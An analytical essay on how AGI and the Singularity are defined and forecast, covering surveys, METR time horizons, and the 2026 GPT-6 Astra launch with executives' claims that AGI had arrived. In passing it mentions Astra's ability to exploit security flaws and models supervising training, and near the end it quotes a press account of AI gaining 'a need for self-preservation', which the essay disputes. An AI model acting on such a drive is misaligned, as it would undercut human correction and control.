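Most of the disagreement between these dates is about how fast AI will improve, not how it is defined. Lifland and colleagues' definition requires more ability than LEAP's, which should make their date later, but it is more than twenty years earlier. LEAP's conditions about cost and commercial release might account for a year or two of the gap, since companies usually want to sell what they build. The LEAP panel also answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which was the main reason Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward. But in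 August, before that assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project already gave a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029.

One can get a better idea of how much the meaning matters by comparing forecasts that differ in only one main respect.

| What stays the same | What changes | Gap between dates |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 survey | HLMI or full automation of labour | 69 years |
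| Metaculus | Criteria for weakly general or general AI | About 5 years |
| Definition of HLMI | Format of the question | 17 years |
| Definition of HLMI | Researchers who took their first degree in Asia or elsewhere | 11 years |
| LEAP's definition of AGI | Experts or superforecasters | 3 years |

The largest gap, 69 years, comes from a change of wording. Part of it reflects how people answer surveys, as does the 17-year gap that comes from the question format. These researchers were probably not thinking of two events 69 years apart, so it would be wrong to treat that figure as the time between two kinds of AI. Stating a definition removes one source of disagreement, though possibly not the biggest one.

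### Replacing AGI with something easier to check

Some forecasters avoid the word "AGI" and choose a target that they hope will be easier to recognise. One of the oldest substitutes is "transformative AI", which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition requires no comparison with the human mind, and a collection of narrow systems could satisfy it. It also emphasises consequences, which governments need to plan for. However, people might recognise such a revolution only decades after it began, and its date would depend on laws and investment as well as on what AI can do.

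To make the idea easier to measure, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could automate. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time, which suggests that forecasters should always say whether they mean "most" tasks or "nearly all". But nobody has a complete list of paid tasks or an agreed way to count them, so the respondents' median estimate that AI could already do 21.5% of them in 2018 is less precise than it looks.

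The AI Futures Project instead chose a milestone within AI companies. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, applies roughly the same idea to research staff. These definitions identify the stage that matters for an intelligence explosion without requiring AI to write poetry or understand jokes. But no company is likely to face the choice they describe, so outsiders would have to guess what a company's managers would prefer, and the managers might disagree.

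To forecast the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied on METR's time horizon. METR records how long human experts take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time, such as 80%. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours fails about one in five tasks that take an expert three hours. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, forecasters can estimate when it will reach any given length.

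In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Newer models had longer horizons than he had expected, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of expert work to one. With a four-month doubling time, that lower requirement moves the date forward by log₂(3) × 4, or about six months. So perhaps a third of the shift came from a new view of what the milestone requires, even though its definition had not changed.

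In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. By August, they had also begun to look at how much AI speeds up engineers and how much money AI companies earn. Both can be measured too, but they have a similar weakness, because somebody still has to decide how large a speed-up means the company could do without its engineers.

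The time horizon is more useful when forecasters predict the number itself, because one can check that forecast much sooner than a forecast of AGI in 2050. The LEAP panel did this in spring 2026, and the median expert expected the best 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

Even with a measurable target, forecasts differ. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. At Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, getting from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours would take less than six months. These groups were all forecasting the same target, so they disagree about how long the trend will continue.

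The time horizon is easy to measure, but it covers only software tasks. A model that can program for a whole day might be poor at running a meeting or noticing that a customer is upset, and no particular number of hours marks the arrival of AGI. Transformative AI keeps the breadth that people associate with "AGI" but is hard to recognise. The Automated Coder falls between transformative AI and the time horizon in both breadth and ease of measurement.

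### Whether the word turns gradual change into one date

The question "When will AGI arrive?" implies that AGI is either absent or present on any given day. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that the question combines: AI becomes able to do something, businesses adopt it, and society changes as a result. They think governments should instead ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures. Mowshowitz's round-up of revised forecasts, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), likewise has a section headed "Time Until What?"

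Reducing a forecast to one year can lose a lot of information. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a critic could call the forecast wrong, even though the forecaster gave that outcome an 80% chance.

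Giving a single year for any threshold, including the Superhuman AI Researcher, can hide how uncertain the date is, so the problem is only partly due to the word "AGI". People also talk about the year the world will pass 1.5 degrees of warming, but climate scientists can say exactly what they are measuring, so the public loses only the uncertainty about the date. A single year for AGI can also hide which ability the forecaster expects and whether anyone will be using it.

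Lower standards for AGI can't fully explain why forecast dates have moved earlier, because the dates have also moved in forecasts with fixed wording. The median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six years. The date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues found the same direction of change for other definitions and methods. Hassabis's forecast went from "three to five years" in June 2026 to "two to three years" in October, as reported in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and he still described AGI as having all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

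Respondents in 2023 may have pictured "every task" differently after using ChatGPT, even though the wording hadn't changed. The results of narrower forecasts are better evidence because other people can check them. In an earlier LEAP survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a set of questions that changes over time. Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

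Todd compared many such forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, whose six-month predictions generally took six to eighteen months to come true. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found a better record among forecasters who already expected rapid progress, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly about right. People who had expected slower progress therefore had good reason to move their dates earlier without changing their definition of AGI.

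Forecasters improve by comparing their predictions with what happened, which they cannot do when a prediction's terms are undefined. The *State of AI Report*, published every autumn by the investor Nathan Benaich, is unusual in including grades for its own predictions. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, two of last year's ten were graded right, five partly right and three wrong, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions must be graded on all of them. The 2026 edition makes nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last is simply "AGI 2027", and Lee notes that it is the only one without a definition. Benaich will have to choose a definition before he can grade it next autumn.

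## The 2026 announcements that AGI and the Singularity had arrived

By the time Benaich predicted AGI for 2027, leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia had announced that it was here, and OpenAI's chief executive had also announced the Singularity. They gave no definitions either.

In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July, Sam Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He called it "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table" and expected it to be "hugely positive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). 龙 reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that, at about the same time, Altman told another podcast that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's best model, was close to the threshold.

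By Altman's account, the Singularity had begun before AGI existed. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the Singularity as the point when AGI outpaces human intelligence, which would require AGI to exist first. Altman's order makes sense if the Singularity is instead a loop in which AI improves AI, because a system can be good at AI research without being good at everything else.

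In August, Altman said in Heath's TIME article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026) that OpenAI would have an internal system worth calling AGI by the end of the year. Then, on the *Sources* podcast, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The Guardian, as summarised by AInauten, reported that he made that remark only days before OpenAI's next big launch. Altman can dislike the term and still expect OpenAI to build something that fits it, but if the term is very poorly defined, saying that AGI is "sort of" here tells a listener very little.

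Altman had made similarly vague claims before. Windows Central reported that he told the *Big Technology Podcast* that AGI might already have "whooshed by". He also told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that literal AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs. The Verge covered the exchange in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

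### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended that day's press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman's claims differ in strength. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". This is hard to refute, because it is about whether a feeling is reasonable, and an era can begin without any particular system being AGI. Information Age quotes his prediction that people will one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes his most direct claim, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

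But he also told the Washington Post that it was "up to the reader to decide for themselves", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. That treats the claim more like a critic's opinion that a film is a masterpiece than an engineer's statement that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes.

Reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect, since OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped the AGI clause in April. An expert panel therefore no longer had to verify a claim of AGI. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a quotation that Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took from The New Stack's account of the briefing.

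Greg Brockman seems to have given up on a definition some time ago. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he calls AGI "this blurry thing" and recalls that OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He now thinks that the previous model, Astra or the next one will "cross most people's AGI threshold", which depends on people's opinions as well as on the models.

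Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told investors in August that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. This is an odd use of "general", since one could say the same of a collection of narrow programs. A few days after the Astra launch, he dropped the qualification and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang is not a neutral judge, because Nvidia supplies the chips for OpenAI's largest training runs.

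Siegler found OpenAI "flippant". He reasoned that if AGI has become a marketing term, Brockman had nothing to lose by using it for marketing, but the public would wrongly take it to mean that the whole world was about to change overnight. He thought it mattered more that, according to the briefing, Astra is the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training. That is evidence about whether AI is helping to build AI, but it got much less attention than the claim about AGI.

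### What Astra can do

Astra's most important new skill is using a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and working the mouse and keyboard. Until recently, a developer who wanted an AI system to operate a program usually had to write a special connector for it, and many programs offer no way to attach one. Brockman told Stratechery that computer use is "almost this universal connector". If an AI can use any software a person can, it can attempt a very wide range of jobs, which is probably the best argument for mentioning generality at all.

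*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) lists some of these jobs. Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D model of a city, animate a car's transmission and draft a tax return. It helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. It can also find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, so OpenAI restricted access to its strongest hacking abilities.

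Its scores vary a lot. AGI Society collected most of those below from OpenAI, and the ExploitBench score comes from Forlini.

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploiting security flaws | 100% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carrying out tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through typed commands | 57.9% |
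| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |

These percentages can't be compared directly, because each test's makers decided how hard to make it. Still, someone might want to check Astra's office work, given its 72.6% score on OSWorld. If a morning's work consisted of ten tasks as hard as OSWorld's, and success on one didn't affect the others, Astra would complete all ten about 4% of the time. People make mistakes too, and most office tasks are probably easier than OSWorld's, but someone who needs all ten done could reasonably be impressed by Astra and still not call it AGI.

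### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The society observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". It grew out of the community that popularised the name AGI, so it has an interest in what the word means, but anyone can check this observation by reading Brockman's and Huang's statements.

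The comparison shows that little of the older thinking about AGI applies directly to Astra. The society starts with Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for both tests. Other entries, such as Wozniak's coffee test and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, require a body or a vehicle. Nobody had tested Astra on several of the proposed dimensions.

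AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with what another has done. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer can check. The result is strong evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra. Goertzel and his colleagues had wanted a single system that could do many things, and adding up the achievements of several models doesn't show that such a system exists.

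### Ten tasks, of which eight would be enough

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he had agreed with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, as the terms of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, they specified that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The ten, in shortened form, are:

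- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies without making up facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check;
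- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar;
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Some of these tasks repeat tests that Marcus proposed with Ernest Davis, which also included cooking. Astra has made visible progress on at least two of the tasks. Its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can learn unfamiliar games, and its work on Navier–Stokes shows that it can formalise a very hard proof, though the task is to formalise proofs in general.

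A system that did everything on the list except the last three tasks would score seven. To reach eight, it would need at least one achievement at the level of a major prize, which hardly any human has managed. Marcus's one-sentence definition requires only intelligence "comparable to (or beyond)" a person's, yet nearly everyone would fail his test. The high bar makes sense in a bet, where each side wants terms it can defend, and Marcus and Brundage called eight successes strong evidence rather than a definition. But scoring below eight wouldn't show that a system is less general than an ordinary person.

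The list improves on Brockman's and Huang's statements in one respect. Two people who disagree about Astra could use it to identify which tasks they disagree about, although they might need a panel to judge the screenplay.

### One model and many verdicts

Researchers who looked at Astra reached very different conclusions, and most of the differences follow from what they think AGI requires.

| Who | What AGI requires | Verdict on Astra |
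|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | An open-ended range of tasks | AGI, but so were the first large language models |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | All human cognitive abilities | Probably not |
| Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher | Learning and reasoning better than people after reading far less | Not yet |
| Ben Goertzel | Creativity, among other things | Not yet |
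| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | Nobody has a stable enough definition | No grounds for saying so |

Agüera y Arcas bases his position, which he first set out with Peter Norvig in 2023, on a distinction between generality and ability, not only on a low standard. He explained to Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Developers trained those models only to predict the next word, but doing that well requires learning a great deal about the world as well as grammar. He therefore thinks language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

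Brain damage can take away a person's speech but leave them able to play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can call on other software where they are weak. Like Brockman, who makes a similar argument about computer use, he holds that one skill gives access to nearly all the others. If Agüera y Arcas is right, though, AGI already existed before the Astra launch, which only made it more capable.

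Johnson objects for a different reason. She told Information Age that "AGI has a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", and she doesn't believe that Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her premise is sound, but if nobody has a usable criterion, the claim that Astra is not AGI is as hard to support as the claim that it is.

A good way to find out how much of a dispute is about a word is to ban the word and see what people still disagree about. Without "AGI", some disagreements about Astra largely disappear. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree that it learned from far more text than anyone could read. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do on his own, but faster, and Brockman might accept that for much office work.

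Other objections survive. Walsh said he would "eat my hat" if researchers couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, a prediction that someone could test in an afternoon. Fried noted that it remained to be seen how well Astra would handle advanced real-world work without critical errors, and employers will find that out whatever they call Astra. Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is partly about the word "creative", because mathematicians could agree on exactly what Astra contributed to the result on prime numbers and still argue over whether the word applied.

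An exchange in Brockman's Stratechery interview shows the same mixture. The interviewer thought AGI might mean a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman said it doesn't matter whether memories are stored inside the model or in notes it writes for itself, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the notes a workaround, while Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, including the notes. They could all agree about how Astra's memory works and still disagree about whether to count it toward AGI.

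### In the Singularity in July, on its eve in December

Altman said in a podcast from the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December, that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In July he had said it was "in" the Singularity. The two statements cannot both be true unless the meaning of "singularity" changed in between.

The table tries the main meanings on both.

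| Meaning of "Singularity" | "In" it in July? | "On the eve" of it in December? |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research, with people still involved | Yes, probably | No, it had already begun |
| AI improves itself without people | No | Possibly |
| People can no longer understand or predict what happens | No | Possibly |
| Technology changes exponentially | Yes, but so it was decades ago | Yes, in the loose sense that faster change always lies ahead |

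Only exponential change makes both statements true, and it does so too easily, since Altman could have said both things in 1990.

A more interesting way to reconcile them is to let the meaning change from the weak feedback loop to the full one. By July, AI was clearly helping to build AI. Brockman gave Stratechery an example from the design of OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño. A month before a deadline, the engineers could either study the improvements a model had made or let it look for more. They knew the design was correct, so they let it continue. When they read the changes later, they found that many had been on their own list, but they would never have got round to them. This is a small instance of the chip-technology loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, though engineers still set the task and checked the result.

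In December, Altman spoke of a time when people might "push the button on full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, so he evidently thought nobody had done so yet. He was not very confident that it would go well for people, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. The July and December remarks can both be true if the first was about AI helping with research and the second was about AI doing research alone.

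This reading may be too charitable. ABC News supplied the explanation that the Singularity is when AI can improve itself, and the podcast remarks it quotes contain no definition. Altman's mood had certainly changed between July and December, and he may simply have been excited at first and more careful later.

The December interview also touches on Vinge's sense of "Singularity" as a limit of knowledge. Altman said it was hard to have good intuitions about models much smarter than people, and that he couldn't confidently predict 2029. He wanted governments to cap how far AI can exceed human intelligence, so that people can still follow what is happening and "make good predictions about the future". In Vinge's terms, that is a proposal to stop short of the Singularity. Like Vinge, Altman still made predictions about what lies beyond that limit, including nanobots, a space elevator and an end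 to the common cold. He also doubted, as Kurzweil did, that the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too.

### Other labels, and the move to "superintelligence"

The companies use several terms for what they are building. When asked in Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* what united OpenAI's many announcements, Altman named "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" as if they were one goal. AGI and superintelligence are far apart on most definitions. A machine that could do what a typical office worker does might count as AGI but would be nowhere near superintelligence.

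Dario Amodei defined his preferred term, "powerful AI", in more detail. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do everything a person can do through a computer, and able to work on its own for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each much faster than a human. Readers can check a model against each of these properties. Astra can operate a computer, for example, but its OSWorld score suggests that it can't yet do everything a person can do with one. The name "powerful AI" is even vaguer than "AGI", so the term is an improvement only when it is used with this description.

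By 2024, Altman had begun to associate the important events with superintelligence instead of AGI. He said at a New York Times conference that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and that "it will matter much less". He expected the world to mostly carry on as before, and many of the dangers to come later, in the long period between AGI and superintelligence. Heath, writing in The Verge, interpreted this as an attempt to lower expectations. It also makes an announcement of AGI less informative, because if the world looks much the same before and after AGI, a reader can't tell from daily life whether it has arrived.

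By autumn 2026 some executives were calling existing AI "superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk used the word in place of "AI" on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, which cited CNBC. Zuckerberg had earlier committed Meta to "building full general intelligence", according to Fortune. Tom's Guide objected that "calling something 'super' doesn't make it so" and asked for evidence. If "superintelligence" comes to mean Meta's current products, people who worry about machines far beyond human ability will need yet another word for such machines.

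Musser describes a reversal behind these announcements. Researchers used to redraw the line between humans and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading AI companies now try to erase it. Critics have often accused sceptics of moving the goalposts, but the companies have also moved them, in whichever direction suited their next announcement.

### What the news told readers

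Most people heard about Astra from news reports, which had to explain "AGI" in a sentence. Franzen's (2026) VentureBeat article, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but other reports used different definitions.

| Report | What AGI means |
|---|---|
| Franzen | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work |
| Forlini | Does all economically valuable work as well as humans or better (OpenAI's former definition, as Forlini gives it) |
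| Constantin | Generally smarter than humans |
| Information Age | Equally as intelligent as humans |
| TechRadar | Matches human intelligence across a broad range of tasks |
| Windows Central | Surpasses human cognitive abilities |

Franzen, Forlini and Constantin wrote about the same launch on the same day. Forlini appears to be paraphrasing the charter, but her version requires a system to match people at every job, whereas the charter requires it to outperform them at most paid work. A system that outperformed people at 70% of paid work and failed at the rest would therefore meet only the charter's standard. Franzen's readers could also have concluded that OpenAI claimed Astra was better than people at most paid work, which is much more specific than anything Brockman is quoted as saying.

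Several reporters warned readers that AGI has no agreed definition. Forlini wrote that researchers dispute the exact definition. TechRadar said that nobody can agree on "which tasks, which humans, or what counts as intelligence", and Windows Central called AGI a buzzword that executives use with a different meaning each time.

Explanations of the Singularity also varied. In July, ABC News described it as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, leading to progress that may be hard to control. Sanders, in Newsweek, described it as a turning point at which AI advances so fast that it "transcends human control and comprehension". ABC's explanation is mainly about a mechanism, while Sanders's is about an outcome. Sanders told readers that the Singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. But his account of the intelligence explosion says the AI develops a need for self-preservation, which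 Good's argument neither includes nor requires, because a machine could design better machines without caring whether it survived.

Films probably shape the public's idea of AGI more than any of these definitions do. Musser's article begins with the dates on which HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, came to life. TechRadar opens with Skynet again failing to arrive on schedule, and Siegler begins and ends with *Terminator 2*. The writers were joking, but the films supply a picture in which a machine wakes up on a particular day and turns on its makers. Brockman, by contrast, told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces. Agüera y Arcas finds that many people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

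No good poll seems to exist on what the public takes either word to mean. Asking people when they expect AGI wouldn't show what they mean by it, since two people could name the same year but picture different machines. Pollsters could learn more by describing several systems and asking which are AGI. The systems could include one that does any office job, one that can also cook and repair a car, and one that is conscious.

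Such a poll would also test Brockman's prediction that OpenAI would soon cross "most people's AGI threshold". If 40% of people required only office work, 35% also required cooking and car repairs, and 25% required consciousness, then even a model that did every office job perfectly would meet the threshold of only 40% of people, short of a majority.
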